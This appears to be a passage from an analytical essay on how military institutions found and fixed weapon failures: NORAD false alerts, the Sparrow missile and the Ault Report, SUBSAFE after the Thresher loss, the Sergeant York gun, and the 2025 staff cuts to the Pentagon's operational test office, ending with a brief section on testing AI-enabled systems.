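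The evidence on learning mostly favours Sagan. The Department of Defense repaired each fault within months, and it reacted more calmly in June 1980, when NORAD launched no fighters. But NORAD had kept no records of false data from its own equipment before that June, though its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year. A smaller false alert on 28 May had not prevented the larger one on 3 June. Brown had told Carter in a report that the November alarm was reassuring overall, but Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the alarm that officials' complacency about such alerts disturbed him.

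Auditors and senators did not fully agree on how serious the false warnings had been. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and blamed lax test procedures as well as the faulty chip. By then NORAD had added a test site and new message checks, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* records that false events had continued.

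## The Sparrow missile over Vietnam and the Ault Report

The AIM-7 Sparrow was the main weapon of the F-4 Phantom, the fighter that both the US Navy and the US Air Force flew over North Vietnam. Before the war, test reports predicted that 71 percent of Sparrows would hit. In combat between 1965 and 1968, about 8 percent did. Like the Mark 14's trials, the Sparrow's had left out the conditions of real use, and crews again discovered the failures in combat. The Navy and the Air Force chose different remedies for the same missile on the same aircraft, which allows a rare comparison.

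### What it took to hit

The Sparrow had no radar transmitter, so the Phantom's radar illuminated the target and the missile steered towards the echo. The two-man crew had to find the enemy on radar, lock on, set the right switches, fire, and keep the radar locked until the missile arrived. If the lock broke, the missile flew off course. Its 65-pound warhead could explode without a direct hit, so crews had to fire from at least about 3,000 feet away to protect their own aircraft. Fino (2015), in *All the Missiles Work*, traces the design to the war that planners expected in the 1950s, in which fighters would intercept Soviet bombers flying high and straight.

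The Phantom's other missile, the Sidewinder, steered towards the heat of a jet's exhaust. It was simpler than the Sparrow and needed no radar lock, but early versions worked only when fired from a narrow cone behind the target by a Phantom that was not turning hard. The first Phantoms had no gun.

The Sparrow was also slow to launch. The radar and missile needed about 3.8 seconds to settle, and another 1.4 seconds passed between the trigger and the launch. An aircraft in a level turn at speed *v*, pulling *n* times the force of gravity, changes its heading (in radians per second) at

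rate of turn = *g*√(*n*² − 1)/*v*

A fighter pulling 4 *g* at 450 knots turns about 9.4 degrees per second. It could turn 49 degrees during the delay, while a bomber on a steady course would not have turned.

### Tests and combat

The Air Force knew little about how its own version of the Phantom would perform with the Sparrow. It planned 46 Sparrow shots in an evaluation that began in August 1964, after the aircraft had entered service. Crews launched only four, and the scoring equipment failed every time. The evaluators nevertheless called the aircraft's ability to deliver its missiles "somewhat apparent". The Pentagon did not yet have an independent office that could insist on a repeat.

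On 17 June 1965, two Navy Phantoms used the Sparrow to score the first confirmed American air-to-air kills of the war, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of June 16*. But between 23 April and 11 May 1966, Air Force crews fired 13 Sparrows, tried to fire three more that never left the aircraft, and shot down one MiG. If the predicted rate of 71 percent had been right, the chance of one hit or none in 13 shots would have been about three in a million. A handful of realistic shots before the war would have shown that something was badly wrong.

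Later firings confirmed this. During Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, Sparrows scored 27 hits in 340 launches and Sidewinders 29 in 187, according to *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

Combat differed greatly from the tests, in which targets flew high and did not manoeuvre. Most fights over North Vietnam took place below 20,000 feet against small fighters that turned tightly. Near the ground, the Phantom's radar struggled to distinguish a MiG from the terrain behind it.

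Crews also had to get much closer to their targets than the designers had intended. They had no reliable electronic means of telling friend from foe, so the rules usually required them to identify a target by eye before firing. On 10 July 1965, four Air Force Phantoms detected two MiG-17s at 33 miles. By the time the crews could identify the MiGs by eye, the range was too short for a Sparrow. The crews fired eight Sidewinders instead and shot down both MiGs.

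The missiles used in Vietnam had also been through harsher conditions than those in the tests. Aircraft carried them on repeated flights before firing them, and on carriers they went through repeated take-offs and landings. In the heat and humidity of Southeast Asia, the compound that sealed the Phantom's electrical connectors turned to a tarry gum. Each aircraft had 600 of these connectors, and the Air Force had to replace them all.

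In one fight on 23 April 1966, Sparrows failed in several ways. Air Force crews fired five. They launched one from too close, the motors of two never ignited, one missed, and one hit. A pilot who saw only that his missile had missed could not easily tell why.

### Captain Ault follows the missile

Several inquiries had looked into the problem before the Navy's best-known one, the Ault Report. In the summer of 1966, a team of Air Force and contractor specialists went to Southeast Asia and concluded that the Sparrow would probably rarely hit its target even if properly maintained. In October 1967, the Pentagon's Project Red Baron published the first volume of its study of individual air battles, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia*.

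In July 1968, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the head of the Navy, ordered a review of the Navy's entire process for buying and using these missiles. He assigned it to Captain Frank Ault, who had commanded the carrier *Coral Sea* off Vietnam. During Ault's command, the carrier's air wing had lost fifty aircraft, three of them to MiGs, and shot down one enemy aircraft. According to *The Ault Report* (2010), an article on an aviation history blog, Ault had already proposed improvements to the Sparrow.

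Ault's findings appeared in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969). He thought earlier reviews had each examined one part of the system and kept making the same recommendations. His team followed the missile through its whole life, asking five questions:

- Did industry deliver a good product?
- Did the depots pass it on in good condition?
- Did ships and squadrons launch an aircraft and missile that were ready to fight?
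- Did crews understand what the weapon could do, and did its design suit the job?
- Did the repair shops return a good product to the fleet?

Three civilians and two naval officers each took charge of one question. Between August and November they and their colleagues visited factories, weapon depots, air stations, laboratories and seven deployed carriers. In August they brought more than 200 people from industry, the fleet, the shore establishment and the Marine Corps to a meeting at Point Mugu in California. The participants had to agree on what the problems were before anyone tried to solve them, and they identified slightly over 200.

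In its most useful analysis, the team divided a Sparrow shot into steps, each of which had to succeed. It compared monitored tests of newly built missiles, fleet firings in the United States, and combat firings.

| Probability that... | New missiles | Fleet firings at home | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the radar and missile guidance both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| the motor ignites | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
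| the crew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| the fuse works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| all of these succeed | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it. The combat column comes from the Red Baron records and the Navy's latest firings, which may be why its product is higher than CSBA's 8 percent.

The missile's success rate was about 60 percent lower in the fleet's practice firings than with new missiles, and it fell by a further 43 percent or so in combat. Because the larger drop occurred outside combat, testers could have found much of the trouble in peacetime by firing ordinary missiles taken from ordinary squadrons.

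The figures also show how much each remedy could achieve. If crews in combat had fired correctly as often as they did at home, the overall rate would have risen only from 13 to 18 percent. If the radar and guidance had worked as well as they did in new equipment, the rate would have doubled to 27 percent. This calculation assumes the steps are independent and covers only missiles that crews tried to fire. It leaves out the skill needed to get into position and avoid being shot down.

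Ault's team found causes at every stage. Limited funds had curtailed reliability studies at Raytheon, which made the Sparrow, and at Westinghouse, which made the radar system for the newer Phantom. The radar system broke down after five to ten hours on average. Its built-in tests traced a fault to the right part only 18 percent of the time, so mechanics often worked by trial and error. A defective guidance section took at least 270 days to be shipped home, repaired and returned.

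The Sparrow's motor failed often in combat, mainly because of a design compromise. The missile was built to slide off a rail, but the Phantom had to eject it from its belly before the motor fired. Careless handling added to the failures, and the team remarked that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs".

Crews had reported many of these problems. The Navy had nine kinds of missile malfunction report, which often went to the wrong office, and earlier reports had produced little visible response. The problems they described had not been corrected because nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the fleet's reports.

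The team made dozens of recommendations. On equipment, it wanted the Navy to freeze the designs as soon as practicable and make them reliable, even if this meant giving up some improvements in performance. It advised delaying production of the next Sparrow, the AIM-7F, until the missile had proved satisfactory, and giving pilots a range display they could read while looking outside. On maintenance, it proposed a repair shop in the Philippines, full overhauls and regular inspections. It also wanted every fighter to fire a missile at least once a year, because some squadrons had gone to war with aircraft that had never fired one.

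The team proposed that each Phantom pilot in a fleet squadron fire two Sparrows and two Sidewinders a year in training, and that the Navy build an instrumented range for mock combat on each coast. The whole programme would cost about $62.5 million at the start and $20 million a year. About two thirds of the initial sum was for the part of the review covering aircrews and performance in the air.

### The school at Miramar

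Navy pilots had practised more mock combat since the war began, but Ault's team thought much of it had been wasted. It had not taught pilots to recognize when an enemy was inside the missile's *envelope*, the distances and angles from which a shot could succeed. The Phantom's computer calculated the envelope for a bomber at high altitude, so in a low, turning fight pilots had to judge it by eye.

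An experiment had shown how hard it was to judge whether a shot was in envelope. Experienced fighter pilots from VX-4, a Navy test squadron, fought mock battles over an instrumented range at Point Mugu, and about half of their simulated shots were out of envelope. Even these pilots needed the range's instruments to discover their errors. Without the instruments, a pilot in training could have counted such a shot as a kill and gone on making the same mistake.

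The team also recommended the school that became Topgun, an Advanced Fighter Weapons School at Naval Air Station Miramar, near San Diego. According to the recommendation, commanders at Miramar had already drawn up the concept and plans. Ault's team asked the Navy to let the commanders start as soon as possible, evaluate the school after a trial period and expand it if it worked. War on the Rocks credits the Ault Report with creating Topgun, and the report did give the existing plan the backing of a review that the Navy's most senior officer had ordered.

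The school opened in 1969 inside VF-121, the squadron that trained new Phantom crews. Dan Pedersen, a VF-121 instructor, ran it with eight colleagues. They flew small, agile A-4 Skyhawks to simulate the MiG-17 and tried out ways for a Phantom to beat them. One lesson was to avoid a flat turning contest, which the smaller aircraft would win, and to use the Phantom's powerful engines to climb and dive. Instructors and students reviewed each fight after landing, and graduates returned to their squadrons to teach what had worked. This was almost entirely operator experimentation, though engineers supplied the missile envelopes.

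### New missiles and an old gun

The Air Force concluded from the same war that its problem was mainly technical. It put less effort into mock combat, partly for fear of accidents. After two crashes in training, its Tactical Air Command had restricted how hard Phantom crews could manoeuvre. Crews went home after 100 missions over the North, and the Air Force replaced them with pilots from other kinds of aircraft, retrained in a six-month course that also had to cover bombing. Navy crews usually made two or three cruises to Vietnam.

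Some of the new equipment was worse than the old. In May 1967, the Air Force began replacing its Sidewinders with the Falcon, a heat-seeking missile of its own. The Falcon had to hit its target to explode. Its seeker had enough coolant for two minutes, and the pilot could not stop the flow once it started, so he had to guess when he would get a chance to shoot. Crews made 49 attempts to fire it and shot down five MiGs. Within three months, the Air Force's headquarters in the Pacific planned to go back to the Sidewinder. A "dogfight" version of the Sparrow, which in theory halved the minimum range, arrived in August 1968 and achieved 34 kills from 281 shots over the rest of the war.

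The most successful early correction came from a fighter wing at Da Nang in South Vietnam. In April 1967 the wing received gun pods that the Air Force had bought for attacking ground targets. A central test in 1965 had also tried the pod against aerial targets, but the first three of six missions scored no hits, and the evaluators saw only limited promise. Colonel Frederick Blesse, the wing's new deputy commander for operations, had shot down ten aircraft in Korea and thought the pod had more promise in air combat than the evaluators did.

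The gun pod had to hang beneath the belly, in place of a large fuel tank. To make up for the lost fuel, the fighter wing needed to move a radar-jamming pod so that the Phantom could carry a second tank under its wings. Air Force engineers had estimated that the rewiring would take 1,200 to 1,400 hours per aircraft, but Da Nang's mechanics found a way to do it in 26 hours. The aircraft also lacked a sight that could calculate how far ahead of a target to aim, so pilots aimed too far ahead on purpose and reduced the lead as they fired, which let the MiG fly through the shells.

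Blesse needed permission from General William Momyer, who commanded the Air Force's operations in the theatre. Momyer had once sworn that the Phantom would get a gun over his dead body, according to an officer who argued with him about it at the Pentagon. He told Blesse he was crazy but let him go ahead. On 14 May 1967, two of the wing's Phantoms each shot down a MiG-17 with the gun. Their flight had also fired four Sparrows and a Sidewinder, all of which were duds. Gun pods eventually accounted for ten MiGs and a share in an eleventh.

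Operators had disagreed about whether they wanted a gun. After the July 1965 fight, one of the winning pilots warned that a gun would tempt crews into slow, low turning battles that the MiGs would win. Robin Olds, who led another Phantom wing and was one of the best-known fighter pilots of the war, told Momyer he would not touch Blesse's idea with a ten-foot pole. He later regretted that his wing had not had guns sooner. The Air Force ordered a Phantom with a built-in gun in 1966, but it did not reach Southeast Asia until November 1968.

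### Did training make the difference?

American bombing of North Vietnam stopped in late 1968, and large air battles resumed in the spring of 1972. Before the halt, Navy fighters had shot down 34 aircraft and lost 14, a ratio of 2.4 to one, according to The Aviation Geek Club's *A Memorable Day*. Morgan, in a study of how the Navy and Air Force adapted, reports that the Navy's ratio then rose to 12 to one while the Air Force's stayed at about two to one.

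The Navy's improved kill ratio is based on a small sample. The Navy shot down only about two dozen MiGs in 1972, so a ratio of 12 to one means two losses. Other counts give six to one, which means four. If the odds had not changed since the first campaign, the chance of a record at least as good as 24 to two would be about 3 percent by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. With four losses, it would be about 12 percent. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but it can't be ruled out.

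The Air Force shot down 137 MiGs in the whole war, a larger sample, but its kill ratio varied considerably over that time. From Balloons to Drones' *#AirWarVietnam* puts Air Force Phantoms at nearly one to one in 1968 and the Navy at three to one. The Navy's figures before the halt also include the F-8 Crusader, an older fighter with guns whose crews had specialized in dogfighting. Fino reports that the Crusader had the most kills per engagement of any American fighter in that period. Navy Phantom crews must therefore have started from a lower ratio than the combined 2.4, which makes their later success more impressive.

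Better missiles are a serious alternative to training as an explanation for the Navy's improved results. The Navy had kept improving the Sidewinder, adding a cooled seeker that tracked turning targets better, and some Air Force pilots had asked for the Navy version in 1967. The Air Force developed its own version, which performed worse. In May 1972, Randall Cunningham and William Driscoll, a Navy crew, scored their second victory with the newer AIM-9G Sidewinder, as HistoryNet's *Day of Duels Operation Linebacker* recounts. The Sparrow hardly improved. CSBA puts its success rate at 11 percent for the campaigns of 1972 and 1973, compared with 19 percent for the Sidewinder. Topgun did not fix the Sparrow, whose failures had prompted the Ault inquiry, though it may have taught crews to rely on the Sidewinder instead.

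The two services also fought in different places. The Navy did much of its flying near the coast, where a Navy radar ship could warn crews of approaching MiGs more effectively than it could far inland. *Combat Narratives* (2012), a copy of an official Air Force history, describes how North Vietnam used the pause to strengthen its defences with Soviet and Chinese help, but this should have made things harder for both services.

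The strongest evidence that warning mattered comes from late 1972. Hankins (2013) agrees that the Navy's training worked and that the Air Force's new technology did not, and finds that the Air Force's exchange ratio got worse when the fighting resumed. But in the last three months of the campaign the Americans introduced a ground radar system, which he judges did more than Topgun to improve results. Training probably helped the Navy a good deal, but its effect can't be isolated from the exchange ratios, which also reflect better Sidewinders, more experienced crews and better warning.

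### Crews, inquiries and the slow repair

Crews recognized that the Sparrow was failing more than two years before Ault began work. By the end of May 1966, many in the Air Force had lost much of their confidence in it. But they learned little from combat about why it failed. Ault's team could measure radar failures and missile failures separately on ranges at home, but not over North Vietnam, where the records did not separate the two. The team recommended studying whether missiles fired in combat could transmit data on what had gone wrong.

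Discovery in this case was both bottom-up and central. Crews knew that the missiles missed, and a central inquiry found out why by visiting them and then tracing the missile back to the factory. The inquiry's best-known remedy was a plan that fighter commanders had already written. The gun pod needed much less central help because the wing could make and test the change with its own mechanics and aircraft, whereas no squadron could redesign a guidance system.

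The Sparrow itself took far longer to fix. *FLASHBACK*, an article by an Air Force historian (Duddy, 2025), concludes that the changes made during the war did not significantly improve results, and that the services began work on a completely new missile only after the war. In the 1991 Gulf War, a newer version of the Sparrow hit 51 percent of the time, still well below the 71 percent that testers had predicted before Vietnam.

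## Central checks that worked: SUBSAFE and the Sergeant York gun

A submarine crew whose pipes burst at depth may not survive to report the fault, as Phantom crews could when their Sparrow missiles missed. The US Navy therefore gave the job of finding such faults to engineers and inspectors ashore, under a programme called SUBSAFE that it created in 1963. In 1985, a new Pentagon test office helped to end the Sergeant York, an automated anti-aircraft gun that the Army still wanted. Both are strong cases for central authority, although other central officials had first let the faults through in each.

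### The loss of *Thresher*

USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of fast, quiet nuclear submarines, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians. Nobody knows exactly what happened, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's reconstruction, which Sullivan presented to Congress while he was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements.

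*Thresher* had about 3,000 pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure that were silver-brazed, meaning a silver alloy held the pipes together. The Navy believes at least one gave way and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Blowing the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air should have brought it to the surface, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them.

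During *Thresher*'s last maintenance period, inspectors at the shipyard tested 145 of the joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 percent of them below standard. If the others were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard. But the inspectors had orders to test only as far as they could without delaying the ship, and the Navy sent *Thresher* to sea without finding out how many of the other joints were substandard.

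A crew could not have found this fault safely by trial, because the dive that revealed it would have killed them. Suppose the weak joints gave a submarine a one in a hundred chance of fatal flooding on each deep dive. Its crew would have about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of completing fifty deep dives without trouble, and would probably trust the boat more after each one.

Inspectors in a dock can look for the weakness itself before it causes a failure. If 14 percent of joints are bad and ultrasound detects every bad one, testing twenty joints picked at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.86^20) of exposing the problem, without putting anyone at risk.

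### Signatures, refusals and audits

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive and created SUBSAFE less than two months after the loss. The Navy issued the certification rules that December, changed them 37 times over the next 11 years, and put them in a manual in 1974.

SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not consider whether the submarine can carry out its mission. For each submarine, the Navy draws a boundary around the structures, systems and components that matter for flooding and recovery, and SUBSAFE's strict rules apply inside it.

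Every job inside the boundary has to produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. This includes records of welds, materials and pressure tests, signed by the worker who certifies that the job met the requirements. An independent reviewer checks the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. If the evidence is missing, the Navy cannot certify the work, however well it was done. In 1963, the 2,855 or so joints on *Thresher* that nobody had tested with ultrasound were treated as having no known fault. Under this rule, the lack of test records would presumably have counted as missing evidence.

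Certification can lapse after a repair, so anyone who opens a system inside the boundary has to produce new signed records before the submarine dives again without restriction. The Navy also inspects critical parts periodically for wear and corrosion.

The decision to certify a submarine involves three separate parts of Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. A technical authority, who sets the standards, and the submarine safety office, which runs the audits, must attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The certifying official must also discuss and settle dissenting opinions. The submarine goes through this review before its sea trials and again before unrestricted operations. The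 Bureau of Ordnance faced no such division of power when it defended the Mark 14 torpedo.

SUBSAFE's auditors examine both submarines and organizations. When a shipyard finishes building or overhauling a submarine, the auditors check a planned sample of the work, including some of the installed equipment. They also visit shipyards, contractors, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters to review procedures and watch people work. Many designers and senior managers go along on sea trials, which gives them a personal interest in the paperwork being right. At annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

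### What the loss record proves

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the forty years from the start of SUBSAFE to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented.

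At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those forty years. If losses occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none would be about two in 100,000, so luck is an implausible explanation. But other things changed besides SUBSAFE. The earlier period includes two world wars and several generations of diesel submarines, some of them primitive. Sullivan's rate is also per year, not per submarine or per dive, and he did not say how many of the 16 sank from faults that SUBSAFE covers. Comparing certified and uncertified submarines of the same age and type would be a better test, but a navy could not responsibly run it.

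Events in the mid-1980s provide more direct evidence. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered a review of the whole programme, and the next year it made the safety office independent. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the boundary, and several SUBSAFE components had also failed. A group of senior experts concluded that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat requirements as goals. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 made the work more urgent. The Navy thus discovered that its checks were deteriorating before it had lost any certified submarine, so counting losses would not have revealed the problem.

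NASA later wanted to learn from the programme, and its staff planned to observe a certification audit (*NNBE Interim Report*, 2002). Sullivan was worried about SUBSAFE's future and told Congress that further staff cuts could weaken NAVSEA's oversight of submarine construction and maintenance. NAVSEA had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998, but its net gain was only 300.

### An anti-aircraft gun in a hurry

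SUBSAFE checks work against a specification, which is enough if the specification describes what matters. A weapon can meet most of its specification and still be of little use in battle, as the Army found with the Sergeant York.

The Sergeant York was designed to protect tanks and other front-line forces from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had a crew of three and used a radar and a computer to aim two 40-millimetre guns mounted on an existing tank chassis. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the main account of the programme, reports that the Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. Work began in February 1977, and the Army wanted the first units ready for service in six and a half years.

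To save time, the Army told two competing companies to use proven parts and then largely left them alone. Officials reviewed each design for two days every three months. The Army fixed 12 requirements and let the companies trade away any of 43 others to reduce costs. Ford Aerospace, the eventual winner, gave up night vision. Much of the testing would come after production had begun, including any full trial of whether soldiers could operate and maintain the gun.

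This was a gamble, but not an absurd one, since the Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System in much the same way and had it in service in just over six years. But that system needed no radar and did not have to hit moving aircraft, and its schedule included a second operational test before full production.

The Sergeant York had problems from its first trials in 1980. Both companies' prototypes were so immature that the Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration and started the competitive test late. GAO had advised in January that it might be wise to develop both further before choosing. The Army chose Ford, and a test in the winter of 1981–82 failed to show that the company had corrected all the deficiencies. The Army still ordered the first 50 guns in May 1982. The contract fixed the prices for orders placed by certain dates, whether or not the gun worked, and officials were reluctant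 to lose those prices.

That year the Army also tried to measure the gun's durability. Connor (1984) told the Senate in *Statement of Henry W. Connor* that the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. The testers ran short of time and the gun kept breaking down, so they fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles. The data sheet that the Pentagon sent to Congress mentioned only that the test had included fewer events than planned, so members who relied on it would not have learned about the breakdowns.

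In the summer of 1984, on the orders of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, the Army tested three production guns for five days at Fort Bliss, Texas. The crews did well despite limited training and hit moving targets, but the guns had difficulty keeping up with M60 tanks and coping with jamming at longer distances. The trial was too short and unrealistic to settle much, so Weinberger postponed ordering more guns until after a larger trial. Time reported that Congress then let the programme continue on condition that he certify that the gun met its contract specifications.

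### The tests of 1985

The Army ran a technical test of the Sergeant York gun against its contract requirements from December 1984 to May 1985, and an operational test in simulated combat from April to June 1985. GAO's figures cover both tests.

| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract specifications met, of those tested | 163 | 141 |
| Hours between failures, system that powers and moves the gun | 260 | 36 |
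| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time available for operations | 90% | at most 64% |
| Average repair time | 0.5 to 1 hour | 2 hours |

The Army's test agency estimated that counting time spent waiting for support and on administration would have lowered availability to 33 percent. If failures come at a constant rate, a gun that averages 37 hours between them has a 52 percent chance of running for a full day without one, compared with 32 percent for the Sergeant York.

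In the operational test, the gun defended a friendly force against aircraft in 51 valid half-hour trials. The Army had decided to call it effective if the force lost 27 to 36 percent less to air attack than it did with the older Vulcan gun. The Sergeant York shot down few helicopters, because they could stay beyond its range and still hit the force it was protecting. A perfectly reliable gun with the same range would have had the same problem. A crew could see that a helicopter was out of range, but judging how much this mattered required comparing losses across all the trials.

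Evaluators disagreed about what the trials meant. The Army centre that did the first analysis thought 51 trials were too few, so it gave more weight to over 1,200 individual opportunities to engage aircraft and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency discarded some trials because the aircraft in them posed no threat. It found that the gun met the criterion for protecting the force, but acknowledged that the criterion had limitations. In its official evaluation, finished on 22 August, the Army called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and left out those reservations. The Department of Defense later said that the first evaluation was preliminary and that better data had arrived since. This may account for part of the change, but not for the missing reservations.

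The Pentagon's new Office of Operational Test and Evaluation used the same data. It accepted that the gun, also called DIVAD (Division Air Defense), was an improvement on the Vulcan, but found that it did not adequately protect friendly forces and broke down too often to be suitable for combat. Weinberger agreed and cancelled the programme on 27 August, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. He said this would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). Five days earlier, senior Army officials had told him that stopping abruptly would be unwise and uneconomic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986).

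Army testers were recording breakdowns before the new office existed, and GAO had urged caution in 1980 and 1983. The office therefore discovered little about the gun's reliability. It was more useful at the last step, correction, because it gave Weinberger a judgement from people who did not answer to the Army. But that judgement came in the fourth year of production, after the government had spent $1.8 billion.

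### The latrine and the reviewing stand

The Sergeant York is now best known for two stories. In one, its radar mistook part of a latrine for a target. In the other, which We Are The Mighty repeats, it turned its guns towards a stand of important guests, several of whom were hurt scrambling to get away.

The latrine story was circulating within two days of the cancellation, when the Christian Science Monitor editorial *Scrapping the York gun* described the weapon as having been more of a threat to latrines than to aircraft. The editorial doesn't prove that the event took place, and GAO's detailed history of the tests mentions neither story.

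GAO reported that the gun fell short of two specifications for correctly identifying certain incoming objects, though the details were classified. In 1984 Connor had also listed target classification by the search radar among the requirements that Ford had not yet met. The latrine story could well have come from a radar that sometimes misidentified objects. But the documented case against the gun rests on its breakdowns, its slow repairs and the helicopters it could not reach, and does not depend on either anecdote.

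### An office outside the services

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in September 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross attribute the law to scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York's test failures. The York can explain only part of the law's origin, because its decisive tests were still two years away and Congress could have known only about the prototypes' poor performance.

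The law put the director outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, which buy the weapons, and made the director report directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Before a major weapon enters full production, the director must tell both whether the tests were adequate and whether they showed the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat. The office also approves test plans and reports to Congress every year. It has less power than SUBSAFE's safety office because the director only advises, and the Secretary can buy a weapon against that advice. But the Secretary must then expect questions from members of Congress who have read the director's report.

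Critics object, with some justification, that this kind of testing is slow and comes too late. DOT&E signed its report on the first full operational test of the F-35 fighter in early 2024, years after the aircraft entered service. The objection is even stronger for cheap drones, whose designs can change within months. GAO found in 2025 that many weapon programmes still develop their products in a slow, linear sequence. DOT&E argues that shortfalls are far cheaper to fix when testers find them early.

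The Sergeant York suggests that leaving out tests does not save much time either. The Army had to add tests as the failures mounted, and by 1985 it expected the gun to enter service ten years after the program started, not six and a half. This was still faster than the average of nearly 12 years for seven other major Army weapons, but unlike the Sergeant York, those weapons reached the troops.

### The cuts of May 2025

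On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, 2025). He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. That November, he said at the National War College that the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations (Defense News, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

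This is a serious argument if more people die because a weapon is late than because it is flawed. But Hegseth's memo did not show that the office was causing the delays. A former official asked DefenseScoop who had carried out the review and how they had arrived at 30 posts and $300 million. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites sources who said that the decision was partly a response to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence programme. Warren and Norcross complained that by May 2026 the Pentagon had still given no analysis to justify the cuts.

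The office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that it had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, some had merged, and the Pentagon had cancelled others, so the drop exaggerates the loss of oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per authorized post rose from about two to nearly four.

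Staff told GAO that they were covering kinds of weapons they did not know well, and expertise in electronic warfare was particularly lacking. They lost access to central test data for about two months when the order ended the contract of the research institute that managed the data. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, gave them influence with the services. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for buying weapons, and staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid operational testing.

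GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, but it is probably too early to see one. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is weak evidence of their effect, because the cuts applied for only the last four months of the year it covers. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same share as in the previous nine years. It found four of 11 systems effective, compared with 53 percent earlier, but the sample is small. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports, it could not fully judge performance because early testing had produced too little data.

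By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. According to 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the stated reason was that adversaries could use AI to extract information from them. The worry is reasonable, since decades of reports describe weaknesses in American weapons, but publishing them also let outsiders notice when a fault stayed unrepaired from one year to the next. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online (POGO, 2026).

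### Testing AI with a smaller office

AI systems are harder for the office to test than guns were. A small change in the input can alter an AI system's output, so a table like the Sergeant York's, with one figure for each requirement, would be less useful for predicting how the system will behave in untested conditions.

Before the cuts, DOT&E was building expertise in testing AI. It wrote the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies helped sponsor university research on such testing, including Freeman and Kerr (2024), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*. The reorganization abolished that directorate. Two new units, for cyber and space, regained staff faster than most of the office, and some of their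 skills should carry over to AI. In the 2025 fiscal year, the office also completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, DOT&E calls for more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. It also wants a credible simulated range for testing the hardware and software of autonomous systems together. It plans to study which skills the Pentagon's test workforce lacks after the recent reductions, so in March 2026, ten months after Hegseth's order, it did not yet have a full account of the missing skills.

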